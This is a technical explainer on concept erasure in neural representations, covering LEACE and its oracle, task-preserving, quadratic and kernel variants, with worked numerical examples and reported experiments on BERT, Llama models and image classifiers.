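The mean squared edit is the sum of a term that depends only on P and the squared distance the edit moves the overall mean. Choosing b = E[X] − P·E[X] makes that distance zero, so centring is optimal.

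The whitened coordinates can be rotated so that the first ℓ span the space that covaries with Z and the others have no covariance with it. Each original coordinate is a weighted sum of these whitened coordinates, and so is each edited coordinate. The constraint forces the edited coordinate's weights on the first ℓ to be zero. Because whitened coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the mean squared difference between two weighted sums is the sum of the squared differences in their weights. The best edit therefore keeps all the other weights unchanged, as the formula does.

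This solves each output coordinate separately, so the solution doesn't depend on how the coordinates are weighted. Belrose and colleagues show that the same map is optimal for every distance that comes from an inner product, including Euclidean distance.

If Z is a single number, such as 0 or 1, the formula simplifies. In the form given by *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), with c = Cov(X, Z), μ the mean of X and Σ its covariance matrix, it is

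r(x) = x − c · [cᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)] / [cᵀ Σ⁻¹ c].

The weights Σ⁻¹c come from the least-squares regression of Z on X. LEACE thus computes the best linear estimate of the concept and subtracts from each coordinate the part that this estimate predicts.

Fitting needs only means and covariances, which a program can accumulate in one pass over the data. He and colleagues estimate that fitting their variant of LEACE on n examples of dimension d takes on the order of nd² + d³ operations. Each later edit takes on the order of d operations.

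### An example where the orthogonal edit costs twice as much

Belrose and colleagues give an example with a two-coordinate representation X = (X1, X2). X1 and Z are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and X2 = X1 + Z. When Z = +1, X is (1, 2) or (−1, 0). When Z = −1, X is (1, 0) or (−1, −2). The class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), and Cov(X, Z) = (0, 1).

The obvious edit sets the second coordinate to zero. It equalises the means, and the mean squared edit is E[X2²] = 2.

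LEACE first whitens X. The covariance matrix of X has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), so the whitening matrix W is 1/√5 times the matrix with rows (3, −1) and (−1, 2). Whitening turns the covariance vector (0, 1) into (−1, 2)/√5, which has length 1. The point (1, 2) becomes (1, 3)/√5, and its component along that direction is (−1 + 6)/5 = 1. Unwhitening this component gives (0, 1), and subtracting it from (1, 2) leaves (1, 1). The point (1, 0) has component −1, so LEACE subtracts (0, −1) and again gets (1, 1). The other two points likewise both become (−1, −1).

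The matrix P therefore has rows (1, 0) and (1, 0). Every point moves a distance of 1, so the mean squared edit is 1, half that of the obvious edit.

In the regression interpretation, Σ⁻¹c = (−1, 1), so the best linear guess of Z is X2 − X1. This guess is always right, and LEACE subtracts it from the second coordinate.

Both edits move points vertically to collapse the direction in which the class means differ, but the points land on different lines. The obvious edit is an orthogonal projection, which moves points at a right angle to the line they land on, here the horizontal axis. LEACE is an oblique projection, which moves them at a slant to their landing line, the diagonal x₂ = x₁. The condition P Σ_XZ = 0 determines only which direction is removed, not where the points land. X1 contains no information about Z, but it predicts part of X2, and LEACE uses it to rebuild that part.

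LEACE is an orthogonal projection only when Q and W commute, for example when X has the same variance in every direction. Earlier methods assumed that erasers should be orthogonal because an orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest point on a given line, but here the line can also be chosen.

An oblique projection can make a vector longer, as when (1, 0) becomes (1, 1) in the example. When Belrose and colleagues edited every layer of some language models in turn, this growth sometimes made the activations diverge. They fixed this by mixing the LEACE matrix with an orthogonal eraser whenever the edited data would have more total variance than the original. The mixture still guards against linear probes, because both matrices send Σ_XZ to zero.

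### Continuous concepts and known labels

The formula also works when Z is a quantity or a list of quantities, but then the guarantee covers only squared error. The astronomy study used it to erase a measure of how spatially extended an object is from a model's activations. After the edit, no linear predictor of the measure had a lower mean squared error than a constant. However, the next attention sub-layer made the measure nearly as easy to decode as before.

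Zero covariance guarantees less when the concept is a quantity than when it is a set of classes. Suppose Z is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and X = Z². The covariance is zero, so a linear predictor of Z from X has no lower squared error than a constant. But if an analyst treats the three values of Z as classes, the class means of X are 1, 0 and 1, and a linear probe can separate the zeros from the rest. An analyst who wants to hide age bands should therefore erase a one-hot vector of bands.

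If the label of every example is known when the edit happens, a smaller edit is possible. Belrose and colleagues call it Oracle LEACE:

X′ = X − Σ_XZ Σ_ZZ⁺ (Z − E[Z]),

where Σ_ZZ is the covariance matrix of Z. This is what remains after regressing X on Z, with the overall mean put back. For classes, it shifts each class as a block until its mean equals the overall mean. If X is a single number equal to Z plus independent noise, with Z = ±1 and noise of variance 1, ordinary LEACE has to replace X with a constant, at a cost of 2. The oracle version subtracts Z, keeps the noise and costs 1.

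The oracle version can leak more to nonlinear probes than the original did. Suppose X is 1 for 90% of class 1 and 10% of class 0, and 0 otherwise, with equally common classes. The means are 0.9 and 0.1, so the edit subtracts 0.4 from every class 1 value and adds 0.4 to every class 0 value. Class 1 then has the values 0.6 and −0.4, and class 0 has 0.4 and 1.4. The means are now equal, but a probe that looks up the exact value can predict the class with 100% accuracy, up from 90% before the edit. An ordinary eraser cannot add information about the class because its only input is x. He et al. also note that removing a fitted component like this requires the sensitive attribute for every record in the release.

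### Other linear erasers

Three methods that predate LEACE can also meet the condition P Σ_XZ = 0, although their inventors did not prove that they guard. Mean projection uses an orthogonal projection to remove the direction between two class means. Spectral attribute removal (SAL) projects out the leading singular vectors of Σ_XZ, which are the directions of strongest covariance with the concept. SAL guards if it removes as many directions as the rank of Σ_XZ, and with two classes it is identical to mean projection. Fair PCA, a fairness-constrained form of principal component analysis, guards with suitable settings. In the two-coordinate example, mean projection and full-rank SAL both give the edit with a distortion of 2.

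Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier for the concept, removes the direction of its weights, and repeats on what is left. The weights generally don't point along the difference between the class means, so removing their direction leaves some of that difference. Stopping when the classifier's accuracy is low doesn't certify erasure either, because accuracy is not a convex loss.

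In the example, the best classifier uses X2 − X1, so INLP first removes the direction (−1, 1). This replaces both coordinates with their average, X1 + Z/2. The class means are now (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), so a second round removes the direction (1, 1) and leaves (0, 0). INLP has also deleted X1, which is unrelated to Z, and the mean squared change to the representation is 3.

### Experiments on BERT

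Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on the language model BERT, using short biographies labelled with gender and profession. They erased gender from the last layer's summary of each biography, after which logistic regression predicted gender no better than chance. RLACE, which searches for an eraser by gradient descent against an adversary, came close but took around a hundred times longer. INLP did not reach chance with a small edit.

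A profession classifier was 79.3% accurate on the original representations and 77.3% accurate on the edited ones. The true-positive-rate gap is the difference between the shares of women and men in a profession whom the classifier classifies correctly. Its root mean square over professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084, and its correlation with the share of women in each profession fell from 0.867 to 0.392.

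Retraining the profession classifier on the edited representations raised accuracy to 78.1% but also raised the gap to 0.158, undoing about two-thirds of the earlier reduction. The certificate doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees that women and men have the same average linear score over the whole dataset, while the gap compares them within one profession.

He and colleagues have since proved that the two goals conflict. If a binary task label is associated with a binary concept, a representation cannot be linearly guarded both overall and within each task class while keeping any linear signal about the task. A score that separates the task classes tends to be higher in the group where the positive label is more common. To make the group averages equal, that group must score lower than the other among people with the same task label.

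In their X-ray data, about 88% of images with a chest tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. If a guarded score separates the two diagnoses by a distance D in both groups, patients with a tube must score on average 0.77·D lower than patients without one who have the same diagnosis. Their own eraser instead equalizes the means of patients with and without a tube within each diagnosis, on the data used to fit it. It is still a single affine map, so the hospital can apply it to every record without knowing the diagnosis. It no longer guards the concept overall, so its certificate covers only probes that compare patients with the same diagnosis.

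The other BERT experiment removed part-of-speech information from one layer at a time to see whether BERT became worse at predicting words. INLP removed 360 dimensions over 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the 18 tags better than always naming the most common one. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. It barely affected word prediction up to layer 8 and had its largest effect at layer 11, while INLP's largest effect was at layer 6. With INLP, it is hard to tell whether the damage came from losing part-of-speech information or from losing hundreds of dimensions.

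Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, tested this by also removing the same number of random directions. They erased grammatical relations between words (41 classes), fine part-of-speech tags (45) and coarse tags (12). The unmodified model predicted 94% of words correctly. Each cell below gives results for the three concepts in that order.

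| Eraser | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasing the concept | Word accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 779 / 765 / 240 | 9% / 15% / 73% | 5% / 5% / 90% |
| Mean projection | 41 / 45 / 12 | 79% / 65% / 87% | 94% / 94% / 94% |
| LEACE | 41 / 45 / 12 | 87% / 71% / 90% | 94% / 94% / 94% |

For grammatical relations and fine tags, removing random directions did more damage than INLP, so the INLP results don't show whether BERT uses those concepts. Standard BERT representations have only 768 dimensions, and the removal left hardly any of them. With mean projection and LEACE, erasing the concept did clear damage, while random removal did almost none. LEACE did less damage than mean projection for all three concepts, as expected from a smaller edit.

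A probe on the LEACE-edited representations still predicted grammatical relations with 14% accuracy, compared with 11% for always choosing the most common class. This is consistent with the theorem because accuracy is not a convex loss and new examples can have slightly different class means. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recommend trying mean projection first because it takes less computation, but warn that a few outliers can shift a class mean and misdirect the projection.

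### Keeping information about a task

Erasing one concept can damage others that correlate with it. In the astronomy model, erasing spatial extent lowered the decodability score for redshift by 0.054 at the end of the encoder, compared with 0.011 for a control.

Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, keep the guarding condition and add another. If Σ_XY is the covariance between the representation and a task label Y, their eraser must satisfy both

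P Σ_XZ = 0 and P Σ_XY = Σ_XY.

SPLINCE, also known as SPLICE, has the smallest mean squared edit among the matrices that remove a representation's covariance with the concept and preserve its covariance with the task label. It exists as long as the concept's directions and the task's directions don't overlap. For a binary concept and a binary task, this means that the two covariance vectors are not parallel.

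In the two-coordinate example, suppose the task is to predict X2. Its covariance vector is (1, 2), which LEACE changes to (1, 1). SPLINCE has to send (0, 1) to zero and leave (1, 2) unchanged, so it maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, 2x₁). In the table below, the fixed reader uses the second coordinate as its prediction of X2, and the refitted reader is a new least-squares regression on the edited data.

| Eraser | Output | Mean squared edit | Squared error, fixed reader | Squared error, refitted reader |
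|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean projection | (x₁, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| LEACE | (x₁, x₁) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SPLINCE | (x₁, 2x₁) | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The last column illustrates a theorem of Holsteg and colleagues. If two projections collapse the same directions, linear models retrained on their outputs without regularisation make identical predictions, even if the projections send the points to different places. Mean projection, LEACE and SPLINCE all leave a multiple of x₁ in each coordinate, and a new regression can rescale it freely. The choice between them matters only when the model that uses the output is fixed, as in the later layers of a language model, or is retrained with a penalty on large weights.

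SPLINCE also does worse than LEACE for the fixed reader in this example, because preserving a covariance does not necessarily preserve predictions. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of when SPLINCE should beat LEACE.

The experiments with SPLINCE are encouraging but mixed. BERT was trained to recognise professors' biographies, gender was erased, and the last layer was retrained with a penalty on its weights. The more strongly profession and gender were associated in the training data, the more SPLINCE outperformed LEACE and SAL on a test set without the association.

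They also edited the last layer of Llama language models and measured how the odds of "he" over "she" depended on two scores for each profession, one for the stereotype and one for factual gender, as in "waiter" and "waitress". In Llama 2 7B, one unit of the stereotype score multiplied the odds by 3.59 before editing, 0.85 after LEACE and 0.79 after SPLINCE, where 1 means no effect. The factor for factual gender was 15.71 before editing, 12.14 after LEACE and 24.27 after SPLINCE, so SPLINCE made the model rely on factual gender more than before. In Llama 3 8B, the factor for factual gender fell from 19.02 to 7.68 with LEACE and 13.43 with SPLINCE.

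This kind of amplification is sometimes unavoidable. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) proves that a linear map that removes one direction exactly and preserves another exactly must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. In the example, ρ is 2/√5, so the minimum factor is √5, or about 2.2, and SPLINCE stretches the horizontal direction by exactly that much. At ρ = 0.99, the minimum would be about 7. Holsteg and colleagues report that SPLINCE sometimes fails when they apply it to middle layers.

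*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* measures how much erasing one concept with LEACE reduces a probe's ability to recover another, and trains a transformation, applied before erasure, that lowers this interference. With this transformation, existing erasers improved accuracy on the worst-served group by about 22 points on average, with similar leakage of the concept. A transformation like this doesn't weaken an exact certificate as long as the eraser is fitted on the transformed representations, because the certificate depends only on the class means of the final output.

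*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) connects LEACE to steering, which changes a model's behaviour by editing its activations as it runs. A common way to suppress a behaviour is to take the difference between the mean activations with and without it, and remove that direction from every activation. The paper proves that this is the same as LEACE when the activations have zero mean, unit variance in every direction and no correlations. Otherwise, this mean projection still prevents linear probes from recovering the concept, but it can change the activations more than necessary.

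They also derive LEACE-Switch, which replaces a concept with its opposite and doesn't guard it. It requires Cov(r(X), Z) = −Cov(X, Z) instead of Cov(r(X), Z) = 0, and its formula subtracts twice what LEACE subtracts. In the two-coordinate example, it turns (X1, X1 + Z) into (X1, X1 − Z). Applying the map again restores the original, so a linear probe can recover exactly as much about Z as before.

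## Quadratic probes: equal means and equal covariances

LEACE makes the class means equal. In the four-cluster example they are equal from the start, so LEACE would change nothing, and a probe that multiplies the two coordinates would still classify every point correctly. To certify that quadratic probes fail, one has to show that the classes have equal covariances as well as equal means.

### The linear theorem on a longer list of numbers

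A quadratic probe computes the score

s(x) = b + Σ_i w_i x_i + Σ_{i≤l} a_il x_i x_l,

with one weight for each coordinate and one for each product of two coordinates, squares included. With more than two classes it computes one such score per class. The score is a curved function of x, but it is linear in the weights. If φ(x) is the list of all the coordinates and all their products, a quadratic probe on x is a linear probe on φ(x).

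The linear theorem of the previous section makes no assumption about where the numbers come from, except that their averages are finite. It therefore applies to φ(X) as it stands. No quadratic probe beats the trivial loss under any convex loss if and only if every class has the same average φ(X), which means that for all coordinates i and l and every class j

E[X_i | Z = j] = E[X_i] and E[X_i X_l | Z = j] = E[X_i X_l].

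The average of the product of two coordinates is called their second moment. Within a class, their covariance is the second moment minus the product of their means. So if the classes have equal means, they have equal second moments exactly when they have equal covariances.

The list φ(x) has d + d(d + 1)/2 entries. That is 296,064 for a representation of 768 numbers and about 4.7 million for a 32 by 32 pixel colour image, which has 3,072 numbers.

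In the four-cluster example the list is x₁, x₂, x₁², x₂² and x₁x₂. The first four have the same averages in both classes (0, 0, 1 and 1), but x₁x₂ averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and one mismatch is enough to fail the condition.

The classes can also differ in the spread of a single number. Suppose two classes are equally common, and X has mean 0 in both but standard deviation 1 in class 0 and 3 in class 1. No linear probe recovers anything, but X² averages 1 in class 0 and 9 in class 1. If both classes follow a normal distribution, guessing class 1 whenever |X| exceeds 1.57 is right 74% of the time.

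If the classes are normally distributed, equal means and covariances guarantee that no probe of any kind can tell them apart, because the mean and covariance matrix completely determine a normal distribution. Real representations are rarely normal, and for them the guarantee covers only quadratic probes.

### Polynomials of higher degree

Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, prove more generally that if every class has the same average for every product of up to N coordinates, no polynomial probe of degree N beats the trivial loss under any convex loss. Conversely, if the best polynomial probe of degree N under log loss is a constant, all of those averages must match across classes. The proof follows the linear one step by step.

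Each extra degree is expensive. For 768 coordinates, a certificate against cubic probes has to match about 76 million averages per class.

A cubic probe can also recover a label completely when the best quadratic probe recovers nothing. In the 90% example from "Choosing the probe family, the loss and the tolerance", class 0 takes the values −1 and +9 and class 1 the values +1 and −9. Both means are 0 and both variances are 9, so the example passes the quadratic test as well as the linear one. But the third moments are +72 and −72. The cubic score 73x − x³ equals +72 on every class 1 example and −72 on every class 0 example, so it separates the classes perfectly.

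If representations are bounded and their moments of every degree match across classes, the classes have the same distribution. "Kernel probes: equal mean embeddings" reaches an equally strong condition with infinitely many features.

### Why LEACE on the products is not enough

A quadratic probe is a linear probe on φ(x), but running LEACE on φ(x) and releasing the result can still leave the class recoverable by a quadratic probe. In the example with standard deviations 1 and 3, assume both distributions are symmetric about 0. Then X and X² are uncorrelated, and only X² covaries with the class. LEACE replaces X² with its overall average of 5 and leaves X alone, so every edited record is (x, 5), and anyone who receives it can square x to restore the value that was removed.

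After LEACE edits φ(x), the list no longer consists of coordinates and their own products, so the guarantee against linear probes on the list does not extend to quadratic probes on x. An eraser has to change x itself. Editing φ(x) is also difficult because, with 768 coordinates, the covariance matrix LEACE needs would have about 88 billion entries.

### QLEACE: moving each class to a shared mean and covariance

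Quirke and Belrose derive an eraser, QLEACE, that edits x directly, using each example's label. The theorem requires all classes to end with the same mean and covariance but does not specify their values. QLEACE chooses the values that minimize the mean squared edit.

The derivation uses optimal transport, the study of how to turn one distribution into another while moving points as little as possible, measured here by mean squared distance. For two normal distributions, both the minimum distance and the map that achieves it have closed formulas. For any other two distributions, the minimum is at least as large as it would be for normal distributions with the same means and covariances, and an affine map that matches the mean and covariance achieves this lower bound. The formulas therefore give the smallest edit even when the data aren't normal.

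The method has four steps. Let class i have mean m_i, covariance matrix Σ_i and share λ_i of the data.

1. Estimate m_i, Σ_i and λ_i for every class. Each Σ_i must have full rank, so that it has an inverse.
2. Take the overall mean, m̄ = Σ_i λ_i m_i, as the shared mean.
3. Find the shared covariance matrix S, the only positive definite matrix that satisfies S = Σ_i λ_i (S^½ Σ_i S^½)^½. An iterative algorithm finds it. The normal distribution with mean m̄ and covariance S is called the Gaussian barycentre of the classes, because it has the lowest weighted transport cost from all of them.
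4. Move each example of class i to T_i(x) = A_i (x − m_i) + m̄, where A_i = Σ_i^(−½) (Σ_i^½ S Σ_i^½)^½ Σ_i^(−½).

The matrix A_i satisfies A_i Σ_i A_i = S, as multiplying it out confirms. After the edit, every class has mean m̄ and covariance S, so no quadratic probe can beat the trivial loss on the data used for fitting.

*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026), a paper on changing a model's behaviour by moving its activations, lists two simple cases of the same transport map. If two classes have equal covariances, A is the identity and the map only shifts points. QLEACE is then the same as Oracle LEACE. If each class's variance is the same in every direction, A multiplies all distances from the mean by the ratio of the two classes' standard deviations.

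The one-dimensional example is of the second kind. Here the equation for S makes the shared standard deviation the weighted average of the class standard deviations, (1 + 3)/2 = 2. The edit multiplies class 0 by 2 and class 1 by 2/3. A class 0 example moves by its own value x, whose mean square is 1, and a class 1 example moves by x/3, whose mean square is 9/9 = 1. The mean squared edit is therefore 1.

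Averaging the variances instead gives a shared variance of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.24. This changes the data slightly more, with a mean squared change of about 1.06.

An earlier paper, *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024), moves only one class, such as representations of toxic text, and uses the same transport formula to match its mean and covariance to those of another class. In the one-dimensional example, this means tripling class 0 or shrinking class 1 to a third. Either gives a mean squared displacement of 2 over all the data, twice that of moving both classes to the barycentre.

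Singh and colleagues wanted to match covariances partly because representations still tended to cluster by gender after earlier methods had hidden gender from linear classifiers. The example shows why equal means don't prevent this clustering. Before the edit, the average squared distance is 2 between two class 0 examples, 10 between examples of different classes and 18 between two class 1 examples. After QLEACE, all three averages are 8.

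### What it costs to use the label

Like Oracle LEACE, QLEACE needs the class of every example. A partner who receives a hospital's edited X-rays therefore couldn't edit new patients' images in the same way without knowing which patients had a chest tube.

A second drawback is that the edit can add information about the label. It makes the means and covariances equal by applying a different map to each class, and these maps can leave traces in the higher moments.

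Suppose both classes in the one-dimensional example take only the values ±0.5 and ±3.5, each sign equally often. Class 0 takes the larger size with probability 1/16 and class 1 with probability 35/48, which gives the standard deviations of 1 and 3. Before the edit, the best possible rule is to guess class 1 for ±3.5 and class 0 for ±0.5, which is right 83% of the time. QLEACE moves class 0 to ±1 and ±7 and class 1 to ±1/3 and ±7/3. The two classes now share no values, so a rule based on the exact value is right every time.

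Both classes still have mean 0 and standard deviation 2, so the certificate against quadratic probes is correct. But their fourth moments differ, at about 151 and 22. Oracle LEACE has the same defect.

Image data are especially vulnerable to this. Pixel values lie between 0 and 255, so all images lie within one high-dimensional box. Quirke and Belrose point out that a class-specific affine map turns that box into a differently shaped slanted box for each class, and that a sufficiently flexible network may learn to recognise the shapes.

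### Erasing without the label

An eraser that applies the same map to every example avoids both costs. Suppose it is affine, r(x) = Px + b, and that there are two classes whose covariance matrices differ by D. The edited covariances differ by P D Pᵀ, so the map guards against quadratic probes only if

P D Pᵀ = 0,

and P must also remove the difference between the means.

In the one-dimensional example, P is a single number and D = 9 − 1 = 8, so the condition is 8P² = 0. The only solution is P = 0, which replaces every example with the same constant. The mean squared change to X is then 5, the whole variance of X, compared with 1 for QLEACE. P must also be 0 in higher dimensions if one class has more variance than the other in every direction.

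(Maps that aren't affine can do better. If both distributions are symmetric, replacing x with its sign leaves +1 and −1 equally common in each class.)

An affine map can sometimes keep part of the representation. In the four-cluster example, the variances of x₁ and x₂ are the same in both classes and only their covariance differs. Keeping x₁ and setting x₂ to zero guards completely, because x₁ alone is independent of the label. This removes half of the dimensions. If D has full rank, an exact affine eraser must always remove at least half, because the rank of P can't exceed the number of positive eigenvalues of D or the number of negative ones, so it is at most d/2. For a 768-dimensional representation with full-rank D, that means removing at least 384 dimensions, whereas LEACE removes one.

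Quirke and Belrose therefore propose an approximate version, ALF-QLEACE (approximate label-free QLEACE). After applying LEACE, it compares each class's covariance matrix with the average over classes, finds the direction in which any class deviates most, and projects that direction out of every example. It then recomputes the covariances and repeats for as many directions as the user allows. In their illustration with CIFARNet images, this removed 15 directions.

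ALF-QLEACE leaves the difference in covariance along every direction it doesn't remove, and that difference can be large. On the four clusters, the two diagonals tie as the directions of greatest deviation. If the method removes the diagonal x₁ = x₂, the two points with Z = +1 land on the origin and the other two stay at a distance of √2 from it. A quadratic probe can still recover the whole bit by measuring the distance from the origin. Removing the second diagonal as well deletes everything, so the method never finds the exact solution of keeping only x₁. After ALF-QLEACE, an auditor can't assume that quadratic probes fail and has to bound what they could still extract.

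### Experiments on images

Quirke and Belrose built these erasers to study how networks learn. Earlier work suggested that neural networks first learn simple statistics, such as means and covariances, and only later more complex patterns. Quirke and Belrose removed the simple statistics from three sets of labelled images, CIFAR-10, CIFARNet and Street View House Numbers (SVHN), and measured how much harder learning became.

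They measure prequential minimum description length, or MDL. They train a network on growing portions of the data, record its log loss on validation images each time, and take the area under the curve of loss against training set size. A higher MDL means slower learning.

A fourth method optimises the images themselves, bringing the class means and covariances closer together while penalising distance from the original images. The images remain easy to recognise, but the method yields no map that could be applied to a new image.

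LEACE slowed learning for every architecture and dataset. Making networks wider than about 500 to 1,000 neurons did not reduce the MDL. These results are some evidence that simple linear differences help even very large networks learn, though all of these networks still learned from the edited images.

QLEACE usually slowed the training of plain feedforward networks more than LEACE did. On CIFAR-10, it slowed the early training of two modern architectures, the Swin V2 transformer and the convolutional network ConvNeXt V2, more than any other eraser did. After about 16 epochs (passes through the data), their loss dropped sharply and ended below that of networks trained on unedited images. Quirke and Belrose call this backfiring and attribute it to the label information that the class-specific maps add. Every feedforward network with two or three layers also backfired on CIFARNet.

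The table gives the mean MDL on CIFAR-10 after they had rescaled every pixel value to mean 0 and variance 1.

| Architecture | Unedited | LEACE | ALF-QLEACE | Optimised images | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 10.02 | 11.41 |
| LeNet (small convolutional) | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 | 8.71 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 5.37 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.29 | 9.08 |

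QLEACE raised the feedforward network's MDL by 60% but cut ConvNeXt V2's by two-thirds. An edit that prevents quadratic probes from recovering a label can thus make the label much easier for a stronger network to learn. QLEACE eventually made the label easier for Swin V2 to learn too, but a long initial period of high loss kept that network's total MDL close to its value under LEACE.

ALF-QLEACE, one of the approximate methods, usually slowed learning less than LEACE alone on the original pixel values, even though it applies LEACE and then removes more. Quirke and Belrose suspect that deleting the directions of greatest variance acts like data augmentation, the practice of altering training images so that a network learns more from them. If so, rescaling the pixels beforehand should shrink this gap. The gap did shrink for the feedforward network and LeNet, where ALF-QLEACE then slowed learning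 slightly more than LEACE. It persisted for ConvNeXt V2, and the Swin V2 results varied too much between runs to tell. Quirke and Belrose call the test ambiguous.

The optimised images raised the MDL for all architectures and never backfired. They had a smaller effect than QLEACE in feedforward networks, possibly because the optimisation left some quadratic information in the images. Quirke and Belrose advise caution with every quadratic eraser they tried and regard LEACE as the reliable method.

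### Removing two directions from language models

For language models, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (*MANCE*, 2026) use an even simpler label-free step. After LEACE, they project out the two directions in which the two classes' covariances differ most. They argue that any others are mostly noise, and report that removing a third direction did not help and began to damage other information.

QLEACE would have been hard to fit on some of these models. Their largest representations have 5,376 coordinates, and with 7,200 training examples split between two classes, neither class's covariance matrix can have full rank.

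They tested 13 models on three concepts: sycophancy, the gender of the person in a biography, and whether a response is safe. They trained a new small neural network on each edited representation to recover the concept. The table gives its average accuracy on test data.

| Concept | Always guessing the commoner class | After LEACE | After LEACE and removing two directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% |
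| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% |

After LEACE, nearly everything this network could find about sycophancy was in the two removed directions, but most of what it could find about gender was in smaller covariance differences or in higher moments. These results are averages, and models differed widely. In Llama 3.2 3B, the extra step reduced accuracy on sycophancy from 89.6% to the majority rate of 55.1%, but on safety only from 83.7% to 82.1%.

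One of the figures behind these averages is too low. In Gemma 3 12B, the network's accuracy on gender was 53.9% after LEACE, exactly the majority rate, and rose to 60.6% after the two directions were removed. Removing directions can't add information. Any network that takes the smaller representation as input has an equivalent that takes the larger one, so the probe trained after LEACE must have been poorly trained.

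## Kernel probes: equal mean embeddings

A quadratic probe is a linear probe on a list of coordinates and their products. Kernel probes are linear probes on much longer lists, some of them infinite, that never have to be written out. Like quadratic probes, they fail when every class has the same average list. For the most common kernels, though, equal averages require the classes to have identical distributions, so an exact certificate against these probes is as hard to obtain as complete erasure. Researchers disagree about whether a practical eraser can achieve that.

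### Kernels and feature spaces

For the kernels considered here, the similarity k(x, x′) between two representations equals the inner product of two lists of features, φ(x) and φ(x′). These lists are points in a feature space called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space.

Take the kernel (x·x′ + 1)². If x has two coordinates, multiplying out the square gives an inner product of lists with six entries:

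φ(x) = (1, √2·x₁, √2·x₂, x₁², x₂², √2·x₁x₂).

A quadratic probe on 768 coordinates has almost 300,000 of these features, but a computer can find the inner product of two feature vectors by multiplying the 768 pairs of original coordinates, adding the products, adding 1 and squaring the result.

The Gaussian kernel is exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), where γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Its feature list is infinite. When x is a single number and γ = ½, the entries are e^(−x²/2)·xⁿ/√(n!) for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, so every power of x appears.

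A kernel probe computes the score s(x) = b + ⟨w, φ(x)⟩, where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product in feature space. In practice w is a weighted sum of the feature lists of some reference points x_i, with weights a_i, and the score becomes

s(x) = b + Σ_i a_i k(x_i, x).

The probe's norm is the length of w, whose square is Σ_i Σ_l a_i a_l k(x_i, x_l). Both formulas use only kernel values.

### The condition and the size of a gap

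The mean embedding of class j is its average feature list, μ_j = E[φ(X) | Z = j]. Its inner product with φ(t) is the average similarity between the point t and the examples in class j.

The proof that linear probes can't beat the trivial loss when class means are equal uses the fact that a linear probe's average score over a class equals its score at the class mean. Kernel scores have the same property in feature space, as long as the class averages there exist. They always exist for the Gaussian kernel because its values never exceed 1. So if all classes have the same mean embedding, no kernel probe beats the trivial loss under any convex loss.

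The converse also holds, as it does for linear probes. If some class has a different mean embedding, a small change to the weights lowers the log loss. A small enough change stays within any norm limit B, so the exact condition is the same for B = 0.01 as for probes of unlimited norm.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two classes is the distance between their mean embeddings, μ₁ and μ₀. A probe w gives the two classes average scores that differ by ⟨w, μ₁ − μ₀⟩. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this difference is at most ‖w‖‖μ₁ − μ₀‖, with equality when w points along μ₁ − μ₀, so the largest difference a probe of norm B can produce is B·MMD. For two equally common classes, setting g to the MMD in the earlier bound of Bg/4 shows that no probe in the kernel ball extracts more than B·MMD/4 nats.

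Kernel values are enough to compute the MMD:

MMD² = E[k(X₀, X₀′)] + E[k(X₁, X₁′)] − 2·E[k(X₀, X₁)],

where X₀ and X₀′ are independent draws from class 0, and X₁ and X₁′ from class 1.

In the four-cluster example with γ = ¼, the two points of a class have a squared distance of 8 and a similarity of e^(−2), or 0.135. Points of different classes have a squared distance of 4 and a similarity of e^(−1), or 0.368. Two independent draws from one class are the same point half of the time, so their average similarity is (1 + 0.135)/2 = 0.568. This gives MMD² = 0.400 and an MMD of 0.632. The best probe of norm 1 gives one class the score +0.316 and the other −0.316, and recovers 0.146 nats, just under the bound of 0.158. The best probe of norm 10 recovers 0.65 of the label's 0.69 nats, but the bound is then 1.58 nats, which is more than the label contains and so rules nothing out.

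For these points the MMD is 1 − e^(−4γ), which is only about 0.004 when γ = 0.001. A reported MMD is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the kernel, the scale of the data and the limit B.

Many papers report the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, which also covers concepts with several classes or continuous values. It is the sum of the squared singular values of the covariance between the features of X and the features of Z. If Z is a one-hot vector with no further features, it equals

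HSIC = Σ_j P(Z = j)² · ‖μ_j − μ‖²,

where μ is the overall mean embedding. HSIC is zero exactly when all the mean embeddings are equal. For two equally common classes it is MMD²/8. The usual estimate from n examples is trace(KHLH)/n², where K and L are the tables of kernel values for the representations and the labels, and H subtracts the averages.

A small HSIC doesn't imply that little information is left. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* proves that no formula can convert HSIC under fixed Gaussian kernels into mutual information, because shrinking a representation drives HSIC towards zero without removing any information. If we divide the coordinates of the four clusters by 100, the MMD falls from 0.632 to 0.0001, but we can still recover the label by multiplying by 100. An eraser trained to minimise HSIC could therefore lower it just by shrinking the representation,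 so the paper's method rescales every vector to length 1 before measuring the dependence.

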